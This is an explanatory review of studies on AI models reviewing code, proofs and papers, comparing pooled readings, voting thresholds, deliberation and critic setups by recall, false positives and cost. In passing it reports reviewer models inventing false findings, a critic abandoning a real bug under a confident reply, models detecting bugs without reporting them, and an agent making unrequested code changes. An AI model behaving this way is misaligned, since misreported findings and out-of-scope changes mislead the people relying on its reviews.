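Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs, two short Python functions for each of 540 problems from two public collections, given the problem description and some of the tests. Dong called a solution defective if it passed those visible tests but failed a larger hidden set, and correct if it passed both. This gave 110 defective programs and 910 correct ones. The reviewers read all the defective programs and a random 150 of the correct ones. The defective programs had already passed some tests, so their bugs were probably harder to notice than most bugs in model-written code.

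The main reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, graded each finding as blocking or advisory. One blocking finding was enough to flag a program, so a union of several readings flags a program if any one of them does. A defective program counts as caught even if the finding names the wrong fault. Dong kept the text of one reading to check whether the findings named the right one. In that reading, Terra reported something on only 9 of the 110 defective programs, and two model raters judged that it had described the real failure in five to seven of those 9.

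Terra read every program eight times. To calculate the union for three readings, Dong averaged over all 56 ways of choosing three of the eight, so the result didn't depend on which readings came first. For example, if Terra flagged a program in two of its eight readings, 36 of the 56 groups contain at least one of those two, so the program counts as 64% caught.

One reading by Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective programs and about 4.5% of the correct ones. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of the defective programs (95% confidence interval 20.0% to 40.7%) and 16.0% of the correct ones (10.1% to 22.3%). If the readings were independent and every defective program had the same 10.7% chance of being flagged in each, eight readings would have flagged about 60% of them. They flagged half as many because Terra kept flagging the same programs.

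The eighth reading still added 1.93 percentage points of recall. Of the 110 defective programs, 17 were flagged by only one of the eight readings, so removing a reading at random loses 17/8, or about two, programs on average. Dong had decided in advance to call the curve flat only if the last gain was below one point. More readings would probably have found more of the defective programs, but the experiment can't show how many.

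Repeated readings raised recall and false positives in a nearly constant ratio. Compared with a single reading, recall rose by 1.63 to 1.68 points for each extra point of false positives, whether Terra read the programs twice or eight times.

Dong then pooled Terra's eight readings with eight by Claude Haiku 4.5 and four by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The twenty readings caught 48.2% of the defective programs but also flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. Haiku ran at temperature 0 and gave nearly the same verdict every time, so its eight readings caught only 1.8 percentage points more of the defective programs than one reading did. If Haiku's eight are counted as one, the pool amounts to about thirteen readings.

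### What else moved the figures

In eight readings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4 of the 110 defective programs, compared with 33 for Terra. This gap may overstate how much worse Sonnet is as a reviewer. Sonnet also flagged only 3.3% of the correct programs, and it ran at temperature 0, so later readings had little chance of catching defects that earlier ones missed.

Sonnet also graded fewer of its findings as blocking. When Dong counted a program as flagged if it had any finding, Sonnet caught 59.1% of the defective programs at a false-positive rate of 34.0%, and Terra caught 34.5% at 19.3%. This change reversed the ranking without any new model calls. Under this rule, both models had about the same ratio of recall to false-positive rate, so neither was clearly the better reviewer.

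With four readings, Astra, set to reason at length, caught 32.7% of the defective programs and flagged 10.7% of the correct ones. Both figures are better than Terra's with eight readings, but the 2.7-point lead in recall could easily be due to chance. When both models had four readings, Astra's recall lead was clearer, at 11.5 points, and their false-positive rates were almost the same.

Adding one instruction raised recall more than pooling did. When Dong told Terra to find what the visible tests do not cover, its eight-reading recall rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, and its false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 36.7%. The pool of twenty readings had almost the same false-positive rate, but its recall was only 48.2%. On a fixed budget, a better prompt is therefore worth trying before more readings. The evidence that the instruction led to better code is weaker. In a smaller experiment, the writing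 model revised its programs once after a review. The share that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher with the instruction, but the confidence interval ran from −0.9 to 12.1.

Some of the missed defects may be problems with the task descriptions. A task might be to return the largest number in a list, with no output specified for an empty list, while a hidden test requires a particular one. The twenty pooled readings left 57 defective programs unflagged. Two model raters agreed that for 44 of these, the description didn't specify the value that the hidden tests required. This is weaker evidence than the test results because one of the raters was the agent that ran the study.

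Dong tried to repair 32 of these descriptions by having a model add a rule about the unclear case. The reviewer then diagnosed 9 of the 32 faults, up from none. It diagnosed none of the 23 for which the added rule contradicted the hidden tests. The nine successes came from only five problems, so the result could be chance. More readings also caught some of the unclear cases. After forty readings by six model families, some with the added instruction, the number of unflagged defective programs fell from 57 to 32.

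### Changing the task description

The largest drop in false positives came from rewriting the task. For this experiment, Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps, each with tests written by scientists. Terra reviewed 81 defective and 150 correct programs, each for a single step, without seeing any tests.

The original task text opened with the whole research problem. After eight readings, Terra had flagged 87.7% of the defective programs and 68.7% of the correct ones. It sometimes objected that a program for one step didn't solve the whole problem, which was true but irrelevant. Dong rewrote the text to name the step's function as the deliverable and left the programs unchanged. The false-positive rate fell to 36.0% and recall to 72.8%. The drop in false positives is well established, but the drop in recall is only borderline.

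Extra readings added less recall and more false positives here than on the short functions, so the trade-off measured on one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another. With the rewritten task, one reading flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The other seven readings added 11.1 percentage points to recall and 16.2 to the false positive rate, compared with 19.3 and about 11.5 on the short functions.

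The best pooling result combined a model with an ordinary program. Dong planted faults, such as mixed units or duplicated rows, in 140 small data tables and kept another 140 clean. A program that checked each table against its documentation caught 92 of the faulty tables, and Terra caught 65 in four readings. Together they caught 112, or 80%, and flagged only four clean tables. The program caught every table with duplicated rows, a fault Terra never found, and Terra caught some unit errors that the program couldn't detect.

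### Errors planted in real papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They altered citations, numbers, mathematics and general statements. In one abstract, they changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140, while the body of the paper still listed 14. They made three altered copies of each paper, usually with four errors each, and kept one clean copy.

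They tested twelve reviewer systems, including their own, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with computer algebra, code execution and a step that retrieves cited papers. The table shows six of the configurations. "False flags" is the share of a reviewer's flags on clean copies that were judged clearly false in adjudication.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, errors found | Astrophysics, false flags | Machine learning, errors found | Machine learning, false flags |
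|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, short checklist | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 11.9% | 7.0% | 11.1% | 3.5% |

On astrophysics papers, the short checklist brought GPT-5.5 close to Skepthical's detection rate, but about one in six of its flags on the clean papers was false. Detection rates alone don't show this difference between the two.

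These percentages are shares of flags, so they aren't comparable with Dong's false-positive rates, which are shares of sound programs. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. If one flag were enough to reject a paper, it would probably have rejected nearly all of them, even though only 2.8% of its flags were clearly false. Most of the other flags may point to real problems, since "clean" means only that nobody had planted an error in the paper.

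Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test a pool of reviewers at equal cost, but they did measure how much reviewers overlapped. On astrophysics, the errors found by Skepthical and by Claude Code with the long prompt had a correlation of 0.27. Combined with their detection rates, this means that both found about 49% of the errors:

0.706 × 0.610 + 0.27 × √(0.706 × 0.294 × 0.610 × 0.390) ≈ 0.49

Together, the two would therefore find about 0.706 + 0.610 − 0.49, or 83%. That is 12 points more than Skepthical alone, but less than the 89% they would find if their detections were statistically independent. The pair would cost about $4.14 per paper, enough for seven single calls with the long prompt at an average of $0.55 each. The experiment doesn't show what those seven calls would find together, or how many false flags they or the pair would raise.

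The detection figures are more reliable than the false-flag figures. One of the researchers checked 132 detection decisions on one paper without knowing the judges' verdicts, and agreed with the judges on 127. The models that judged the general flags on clean papers often disagreed with each other, and no human checked their decisions.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In another of Dong's experiments, Terra flagged 90 of 92 programs with planted defects in eight readings, compared with 33 of the 110 with natural defects. The two sets used different problems, so planting may not explain the whole gap. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on errors serious enough to need a correction or retraction, and no model found more than 21.1% of them. Those models are older, but the result is still a reason not to expect 70% or 80% recall on authors' own mistakes.

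### The denominator problem

Measuring recall requires a count of all the real defects, including those nobody found. In ordinary work this count doesn't exist, so researchers often use the list of everything the compared reviewers found instead.

In *E3*, Chaudhuri, Jain and Mundra (2026), of the company Noteweave, did this for 100 papers submitted to ICLR. They compared their own review assistant, E3, with the human reviews, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 merged the points raised by all four sources into a list of 4,598 issues and marked which sources had caught each one. Counting partial mentions, E3 caught 90.2% of the issues, GPT-5.4 74.7%, Claude 73.1% and the human reviewers 61.0%.

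An issue that all four missed isn't on the list, so 90.2% is E3's share of what the group found. Suppose a paper has 20 real flaws. Reviewer A finds eight and reviewer B finds six, with four in common. Together they find ten, so A scores 80%, although its true recall is 40%. If a third reviewer finds five new flaws, A's score falls to 53%, even though A's review hasn't changed. The reviewers' combined findings always score 100% because they make up the list.

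False findings can make the score even more misleading. If A also reports five false flaws and the judge accepts them, A has 13 of the 15 listed issues and scores 87%. Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the judge only the reviews, not the papers, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true, and they report no precision or false-positive rate. E3 may well be the most thorough of the four, but a reviewer that made more unfounded criticisms could get the same result.

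Having a person check the findings solves only the problem of false ones. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed 18 reviews by one software team, with 154 confirmed issues. Different models had reviewed the work independently, and a person had helped decide which findings were real. Of the confirmed issues, 56.5% were found by only one model. Models from one provider found 33.6% of the issues on average, those from two providers 57.1%, and those from all five 100%. Stone points out that the 100% is partly true by definition, because the list consists mostly of what the models found.

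The start of that curve is also too low, because it counts a provider as missing issues in work it never reviewed. Each piece of work went to only two to four models. Kimi K2.6, for example, found 47 of the 100 issues in the work it reviewed, but the curve counts this as 47 of 154. Some of the apparent gain from adding a provider therefore comes from adding work that the others didn't review.

Estimates based on the overlap between reviewers, such as Nielsen and Landauer's, don't solve the denominator problem either. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar method, capture-recapture, which would put the total for reviewers A and B at about 12 flaws instead of 20.

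### Using an outside list

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested models against a list of bugs that didn't depend on the reviewers. It contained 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects had fixed over 18 months, and the models searched the code as it stood before the fixes. The best single run found 20.8% of these bugs, and no model had a precision above 8.1% against this list. But evaluators judged about 85% of a sample of findings to be real bugs, most of which the maintainers hadn't fixed. An incomplete outside list can therefore make precision look far too low.

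Pooling raised recall here too. The union of five runs of the model Muse Spark 1.3 found 26.7% of the listed bugs, compared with 15.9% for an average run. The best single run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% and cost $1,185, while the five Muse Spark runs together cost about $820. But each Muse Spark run reported about 8,400 findings, so five runs leave up to 42,000 to merge and check, compared with about 8,300 from Sol. Evaluators also judged at most 73% of Muse Spark's sampled findings valid, compared with at least 89% for most other models.

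The budget can also go toward more reasoning in a single run. When Paina and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Luna's effort setting from medium to the highest level, recall rose from 7.6% to 17.3%, precision stayed at about 7%, and the cost rose from $15 to $131.

Repeated runs can also add mostly findings that aren't on the reference list. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had Claude models scan ten small web applications for security holes, five times each. They work for Snyk, a security company, and used the output of its scanning tool as the reference list. Across five model configurations, an average scan had between 139 and 153 findings that matched the list, and the union of five scans had 158. Findings that didn't match rose from 71 to 161.

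The scoring partly explains that contrast. A finding matched the list if it named the right type of vulnerability, but two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they also agreed on file and line. Some unmatched findings were also real, including a likely security hole that the models reported in all 25 scans and Snyk's tool had missed. In another application, all 25 scans reported that a function was open to a database attack when it only printed the query, so a vote among the scans could not have removed that false finding.

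### How to read a union figure

Adding reviewers can never lower the recall of their combined flags, so their combined recall means little without the false-positive rate of those same flags, measured with the same prompt and the same rule for what counts as a flag.

The false-positive rate depends in turn on whether the supposedly sound items are sound. In an experiment on reported scientific results, Terra flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean items, and Dong found that eight of those flags identified real mistakes in how the items had been built. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six reviewers rejected 10.6% of supposedly correct programs with a simple prompt and 16.0% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. Many of those rejections were correct, even though the researchers had already audited the labels. Reading the flags on supposedly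 sound items is the simplest way to find the ones that are defective.

To see what the rates mean for a buyer, they have to be applied to a realistic mix of work. Haiku produced 110 defective programs for every 910 correct ones. Applying Dong's rates to all 1,020 gives these approximate results:

| Readings | Recall | False-positive rate | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Share of flagged programs that are defective |
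|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One by Terra | 10.7% | 4.5% | 12 | 41 | 22% |
| Eight by Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% | 33 | 146 | 18% |
| Four by Astra | 32.7% | 10.7% | 36 | 97 | 27% |
| Twenty by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 53 | 328 | 14% |
| Eight by Terra, added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 67 | 334 | 17% |

Going from one Terra reading to eight adds about five false alarms for each extra defective program caught. Going from eight Terra readings to the pool of twenty adds about nine per extra catch. Including the instruction in the eight readings adds between five and six, with no extra calls. If half the programs were defective, going from one Terra reading to eight would add only about 0.6 false alarms per extra catch.

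## Pooled findings against discussed findings

Discussion might remove some of the false findings that a union includes and turn up defects that nobody had reported. Wang and colleagues at Amazon tested this with their Reasoning Jury. They combined one set of independent reviews in several ways, so every method started from the same findings.

### One set of reviews, four reports

Most of the tests used Hard2Verify, a benchmark of 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad-level math problems. Human annotators had labelled each of the roughly 1,860 steps as correct or faulty, and about 780 were faulty. The reviewers were told to mark each error and every later step that relied on it.

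Votes are easy to count here because two reviewers who mark step 7 have marked the same thing, so nobody has to match free-text findings. However, a mark on a faulty step earns full credit even if the reviewer's reason is wrong.

The five models in the strongest panel were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight GLM-5.2. Besides union and majority vote, Wang and colleagues tried two rules that need more model calls, consolidation and moderated deliberation. In consolidation, one model reads the solution and all the reports, checks each finding against the solution, merges duplicates and adds anything it notices itself.

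| | Recall | Precision | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 82.8% | 78.8% | 83.9 |
| Union of five | 88.4% | 72.2% | 81.5 |
| Majority vote of five | 63.0% | 85.9% | 75.0 |
| Consolidation | 82.3% | 78.7% | 83.2 |
| Deliberation | 87.1% | 77.5% | 84.4 |

These percentages imply that the union marked about 690 faulty steps and 265 sound ones, while deliberation marked about 680 and 197. Deliberation removed 68 false marks but lost 10 real ones. The union is the better report only if finding one more faulty step matters more than avoiding about seven false alarms. Software inspection meetings removed a larger share of the false findings but lost a fifth of the real ones.

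GPT-5.4 alone, shown in the first row, correctly marked about 646 steps as faulty and wrongly marked 174 sound ones. Pooling its marks with those of four more reviewers added 44 faulty steps and 92 false marks, which lowered balanced F1. Deliberation among all five beat GPT-5.4 alone by half a point, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. When Wang and colleagues cut the panel to two reviewers, deliberation scored 84.7, as good as with five. Someone who already knows that one model is much better than the others gains little from adding them.

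### Why the majority vote found so little

On average, each member of the frontier panel found 63.3% of the faulty steps, and a majority vote found 63.0%. In a panel of five large open-weight models, both figures were about 43%. Voting therefore used five reviews to find about as many errors as one average reviewer. It improved precision, to 89% in the open-weight panel, because several reviewers seldom mark the same correct step as faulty.

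Together, the reviewers on that open-weight panel found 75% of the faulty steps, but a majority vote kept 43%. The lost findings were errors that only one or two of the five reviewers had noticed. Probability theory suggests that a threshold of two votes might work better than either pooling all findings or requiring a majority, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

### Six panels compared

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with five other panels. The last two columns show how many marks deliberation added or removed compared with the union, estimated from the published recall and precision.

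| Panel | Union, balanced F1 | Deliberation, balanced F1 | Faulty steps marked | Sound steps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five frontier models | 81.5 | 84.4 | −10 | −68 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 82.0 | 81.7 | −30 | −37 |
| Five large open-weight models | 79.3 | 80.2 | −2 | −26 |
| Five smaller open-weight models | 79.4 | 80.8 | −9 | −46 |
| Three copies of gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 82.3 | +35 | +8 |
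| Three copies of Qwen3.6-27B | 73.5 | 72.5 | −23 | −38 |

Deliberation scored higher in four panels and lower in two. Most of the differences are smaller than the margins of error on the individual scores, so the direction of any one comparison could be due to chance. The last two columns are more informative, showing that in five of the six panels discussion mostly removed marks, and that it removed more false marks than real ones.

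Discussion removed almost seven false marks for each real one when GPT-5.4 was on the frontier panel, but only about one when it wasn't. Without GPT-5.4, then, the union is better for anyone who values keeping a real finding even slightly more than avoiding a false alarm. Perhaps GPT-5.4 defended correct findings that the other models would have dropped, but the experiment doesn't show this.

The three copies of gpt-oss-120b are the exception. Their discussion added 35 faulty steps to the findings and only eight sound ones, so it must have found errors that none of the three had reported. But each reviewer rereads the solution before responding, and rereading alone might have found the same errors.

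Discussion didn't reduce the number of findings on DeltaBench, a larger benchmark of long reasoning traces in mathematics, science, coding and other subjects. On 1,226 traces, three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 61.7 by union and 61.5 by deliberation. Only about 17% of the sections they marked carried an error label, so there seemed to be many false findings to remove. Instead, the reviewers marked slightly more sections with deliberation, which raised recall from 61.5% to 63.6% and lowered precision from 17.2% to 16.8%. Either the reviewers agreed on the same false findings, or many of the findings counted as false were real errors that the labels had missed.

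### Why three copies of one model helped

On Hard2Verify, the three copies of gpt-oss-120b working alone found 52%, 54% and 55% of the faulty steps. Their pooled findings covered 74%. That figure would have been about 55% if the copies had always found the same steps, and 90% if their findings had been independent. So the copies missed many of the same steps, but random sampling still led each one to find some that the others missed.

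The copies were also cautious. About 85% of the steps each one marked were faulty, so pooling added few false marks, and 81% of the steps in the combined set were still faulty. Pooling works best with reviewers like these, which miss many faults but are usually right about the steps they mark.

Most of the improvement came from pooling. Pooling the copies' findings raised balanced F1 by about 11 points, from 69.3 for the best copy to 80.2, and deliberation added about two more, bringing it to 82.3.

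Mixed panels weren't clearly better, and the reviewers' ability mattered more in this test than their diversity. The five smaller open-weight models, which included gpt-oss-120b, scored 80.8 after deliberation, less than the three copies. Three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B reached only 72.5.

### What the discussion cost

Wang and colleagues compared the cost of the gpt-oss-120b panel with that of one Opus 4.6 review of each solution.

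| All 200 solutions | Opus 4.6, one review | Three gpt-oss, consolidation | Three gpt-oss, deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 200 | 800 | 2,173 |
| Tokens read and written | 4.2 million | 14.3 million | 31.9 million |
| Cost | $79.13 | $6.50 | $12.35 |
| Balanced F1 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus but cost 16% as much, because each Opus token cost about 40 times as much as a gpt-oss token. This is a good argument for using cheap reviewers but a weaker one for having them discuss. Opus was also an easy baseline to beat. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, higher than any version of the gpt-oss panel, though Wang and colleagues don't report what GPT-5.4 cost.

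The union, which has no column in the table, scored 80.2 using only the first 600 calls. Consolidation took 200 more calls, produced a tidier report and raised the score by a tenth of a point. Deliberation raised it by two points with more than 1,500 extra calls, nearly eight per solution.

The comparisons between union and deliberation therefore use unequal budgets. At these prices, the money spent on discussion would have paid for at least 2.7 more independent reviews of each solution. Nobody knows whether a union of five or six copies would have beaten three copies that discuss their findings. Wang and colleagues list a test with equal compute as future work.

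Balanced F1 also doesn't measure how usable a report is. A union of findings can contain the same error three times in different words, or two findings that contradict each other, and someone has to sort these out. Consolidation and deliberation do this, but only a reader, such as an author ranking reports on their own paper, can judge how much it helps.

The explanations in a report seem to matter. Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 competition answers that a jury had flagged. It got 71.2% right when it saw only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when it also saw what was wrong and how serious each error was. But a raw union also keeps the explanations, so this result doesn't favour discussion.

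The model that merges the reports also needs to be competent. Changing it moved the score by more than six points in both panels of open-weight models, while changing the moderator of a deliberation moved the score by about three. With the original model, merging the reports cut the smaller open-weight panel's recall from 78.5% to 71.3%.

Merging reviews from a single model can work well. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of real code changes, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten separate reviews of each change and then combined them in one more call. Recall rose from about 14% to 30%. The reported F1 scores imply that precision stayed near 17%, so the merged report listed more real defects and more false findings in about the same proportion.

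### A critic for the reviewer

In Adversarial Review, Qiu and Gill used the extra calls for a critic. The critic had to say which of the reviewer's findings were false and name any bugs the reviewer had missed. All the roles used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A judge model scored the reviews of 100 code changes against the human reviewers' comments.

| Arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and critic, revised instructions | 0.533 |
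| Two independent reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS: three reviewers and a meta-reviewer | 0.501 |
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Reviewer and critic, original instructions | 0.457 |

The original exchange did worse than one reviewer working alone. Qiu and Gill attribute this to false consensus, in which the two models agree without enough evidence and their agreement looks like independent confirmation.

Two reviews show how this happened. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful concerns. The critic confirmed all of them and added a speculative bug of its own. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated, and the review's F1 was 0.250. In the other, the critic gave in to a confident reply and dropped a real bug. That review scored 0.286, while MARS reported the bug and scored 0.667.

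Agents in round-table debates fail in similar ways. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) measured how often agents abandoned correct answers during a disagreement and how prone they were to superficial agreement. The two measures correlated at 0.90. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame training on human feedback, which they think discourages models from confronting anyone.

The revised instructions required the reviewer and the critic to settle disagreements by citing code. If the critic agreed, the reviewer had to keep every finding unchanged. These changes raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533 without adding any agents.

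The improvement is plausible, but the test is weak. Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on the same 100 changes and didn't test them on other changes. The lead over two independent reviewers is 0.03, with no confidence interval. The budgets also differ, since two reviewers take two calls and an exchange can take ten. A fair comparison would use several independent reviewers who also had to cite code for each finding.

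The exchange did better when Qiu and Gill measured the repaired code rather than the review. On 105 programming problems, 87% of the exchange's final programs passed the tests, compared with 82% for MARS, 75% for two independent reviewers and 77% with no review. Part of this lead may come from more chances to revise. The programmer could revise the code only once after hearing from the two independent reviewers, but under the exchange it kept revising until the reviewer and the critic both approved at the first attempt.

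On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the exchange solved 75.2%, MARS 72.6% and an agent without reviewers 71.6%. The exchange used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Both tests used the original instructions that produced such poor results on the review task.

Two of those issues show a case where the critic helped and one where it didn't. In Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, clearing a chart also erased settings that hid some of its labels. The other two methods restored the settings afterwards, and their patches failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in the exchange first made the same mistake, but the critic noticed that the code shouldn't have erased the settings at all. The next patch was shorter and passed. In the astronomy library Astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone called a related function, and the critic didn't object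 that this was outside the task. The programmer then made unrequested changes, and the patch failed.

### Looking again, together or apart

Discussion can also add false findings. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In the discussion, a reviewer wrote a report and a list of questions, a separate run of the model answered as the author, and a new reviewer read the answers and reviewed the item again. The table gives averages per item.

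| Arrangement | Model calls | Planted errors found | False findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 1 | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Two independent reviews, pooled | 2 | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |
| Review, questions and answers, second review | 4 | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |

The second review in the exchange found 0.37 new errors and added 3.24 false findings per item, or about nine false findings for each real one. Song suggests that a reviewer that has already found the easy errors invents problems because it is under pressure to produce something, and the prompt did ask for new errors. In a pilot, reviewers also began criticising the author's answers instead of the work, and telling them not to helped only a little.

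Song concludes that one review is best, but this conclusion depends partly on the scoring. The precision score counted repeated findings as mistakes, and 5.6 of the pooled pair's 18.4 findings were repeats. With repeats removed, precision would be 34% for one review, 26% for the exchange and 24% for the pair, so one review would still lead, but by a smaller margin. The pooled pair used half as many calls as the exchange and found more errors, but it also raised more false alarms.

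The best F1 score, 0.393, came from running three independent reviews and keeping only findings that at least two of them reported. This took three calls and clearly beat the four-call exchange. The result conflicts less than it seems to with the Reasoning Jury result, where majority voting did badly. One of Song's reviews found 53% of the errors, about the same share as one copy of gpt-oss-120b. At that level, a two-of-three vote should leave recall roughly unchanged, but Song's reviewers had many more false findings for the vote to remove. Even so, using three calls instead of one raised F1 by less than 0.02.

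Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, compared pooling with a second look on real bugs. They took 1,000 open-source code changes that had each introduced a bug people later found and fixed. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol included the known bug in its first ten findings, averaged over bugs that people caught before and after the change went into the project.

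| Arrangement | Known bugs found | Findings per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 59.2% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| One review, improved by a second agent | 61.5% | 3.6 | $3.62 |
| Three independent reviews, merged | 64.2% | 3.9 | $6.31 |
| Five independent reviews, merged | 65.0% | 4.1 | $9.77 |
| One review, prompt asks for more findings | 66.0% | 4.6 | $1.59 |

Merging three reviews found more bugs than having a second agent improve one review, but it cost more. Both gained a little over one percentage point per extra dollar. Going from three reviews to five added less than a point for another $3.46. Using three different models instead of three copies of one model didn't help either, at 62.1% for $6.24.

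The method in the last row did better than all the others and used less compute than the ordinary review. Yang and colleagues replaced the usual prompt, which tells the reviewer to report only important problems, with one that asked for a comprehensive list ranked by severity. The reviewer had apparently been detecting bugs but not reporting them. Some of the gain from pooling may have come from recovering these unreported bugs.

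A better model helped even more. Claude Opus 5 found 77.3% of the known bugs in a single review costing $2.97, and the new prompt improved that by only about one point. These figures measure only recall, not how many false alarms the longer lists contain, because a finding that doesn't match the known bug may still be real.

### Revising criticisms or generating more

In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that Wang and colleagues left out, though for scientific papers and without a debate. Their system, EquiReview-R, starts from the list of criticisms that Chaudhuri and colleagues' assistant E3 produces. For each criticism, it collects the strongest evidence for and against from the paper and states what would settle the matter. It then keeps, narrows, merges or drops the criticism. For example, if the criticism is that test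 data leaked into training, the system looks for the passage on how the researchers chose their model. It may find that the paper is merely unclear on this point and narrow the criticism to the lack of clarity.

After this revision, EquiReview-R searches for missing problems twice, once without the revised list and once with it. The control used almost the same number of calls to run E3's search for longer. All the systems reviewed 271 papers that Zhang and colleagues had not used during development.

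| | E3 | E3 with more generation | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Tokens written per paper | 8,900 | 24,900 | 24,700 |
| Criticisms per paper | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Papers with a major unjustified criticism | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |

Using three times as many calls to generate more criticism added about four criticisms per paper. Two fewer papers had a major omission, but five more had a major criticism that the review should have dropped or narrowed. Using the same number of calls for revision instead reduced the number of papers with such a criticism from 42 to 22.

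*We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) points out that deleting findings can raise precision while hiding how many of the deleted findings were real, so anyone who prunes should report that number. Zhang and colleagues give two indirect measures of it. EquiReview-R still covered 95.1% of a reference list of issues, compared with 95.4% for E3. In a separate test with inserted problems, EquiReview-R caught 95.8% of them and raised a false concern about 3.3% of the matching clean versions. The control with more generation caught 96.7% and raised false concerns about 10.8%.

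When Zhang and colleagues removed the revision stage, the share of papers with an unjustified major criticism rose from 8.1% to 14.2%. Removing either of the two later searches raised the share of papers with a major omission to about 17%. Revision mostly controlled false findings, and recall still depended on fresh searches.

The judges are the weakest part of the study. Three GPT-5.6 models decided which criticisms were valid and major, and no human experts checked them. The two main judges often disagreed about whether a problem was major (an agreement score of 0.52), although three quarters of the improvement came from cases where they agreed. The study also matched budgets only on calls and tokens written, so a system that keeps going back to the paper for evidence may read more.

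E3 was also a favourable starting point for revision because it already covered 95% of the reference issues, so more searching could add almost nothing on that measure. Extra searches could help much more when a reviewer finds only half of the faulty steps in a proof. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test the lowest-compute alternatives to their revision stage, which are to run E3 several times and keep the criticisms that recur, or to have one model call check the whole list.

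## Votes, vetoes and critics in accept-or-reject verdicts

Many reviews have to end in a single decision, such as whether to merge a code change or accept a proof. Whoever sets up the review has to choose how many objections are enough to reject the work, and whether reviewers should argue about objections or just count them.

### Reviewers that approve too much

A majority vote works badly if most reviewers lean the same way, and models that check work often lean towards approval. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Beyond Consensus*, using comments that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. A comment might identify a faulty line and suggest a fix. People marked each comment from six models as valid or invalid, and 14 models then judged the same comments.

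Most of the 14 recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.6% of the comments were invalid, so a reviewer with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 90.6% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything unread (92.4%). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones. Because so few comments were invalid, nearly four in five of its rejections would be mistakes.

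A majority vote among all 14 reviewers caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. The vote rejects a comment if at least seven reviewers object, which seldom happens when each reviewer objects to only a quarter of the invalid comments. If each reviewer independently caught 25%, a majority would catch about 4%. The real figure was higher because some comments looked wrong to many reviewers. Adding more reviewers who object this rarely wouldn't help. By the condition from probability theory, the threshold for a large panel should lie between 4% and 25% of the votes, which for 14 reviewers means one to three objections.

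The best threshold in the experiment was close to that range. When four objections were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. Across all the comments that people had labelled, it rejected about 140 of the 453 invalid ones, compared with 87 for the majority vote, but also about 250 valid ones. These comments are findings about code, so the panel was filtering another reviewer's report. It used 14 calls on each program's comments and let through more than two thirds of the false findings.

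A veto by a single reviewer would catch a little under three quarters of the invalid comments but could reject up to 42% of the valid ones. None of the 14 reviewers rejected the remaining invalid comments, so no voting rule can catch them. Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to find that four was the best threshold. Anyone who copies the method needs a labelled sample of their own work, because four out of 14 may not suit it.

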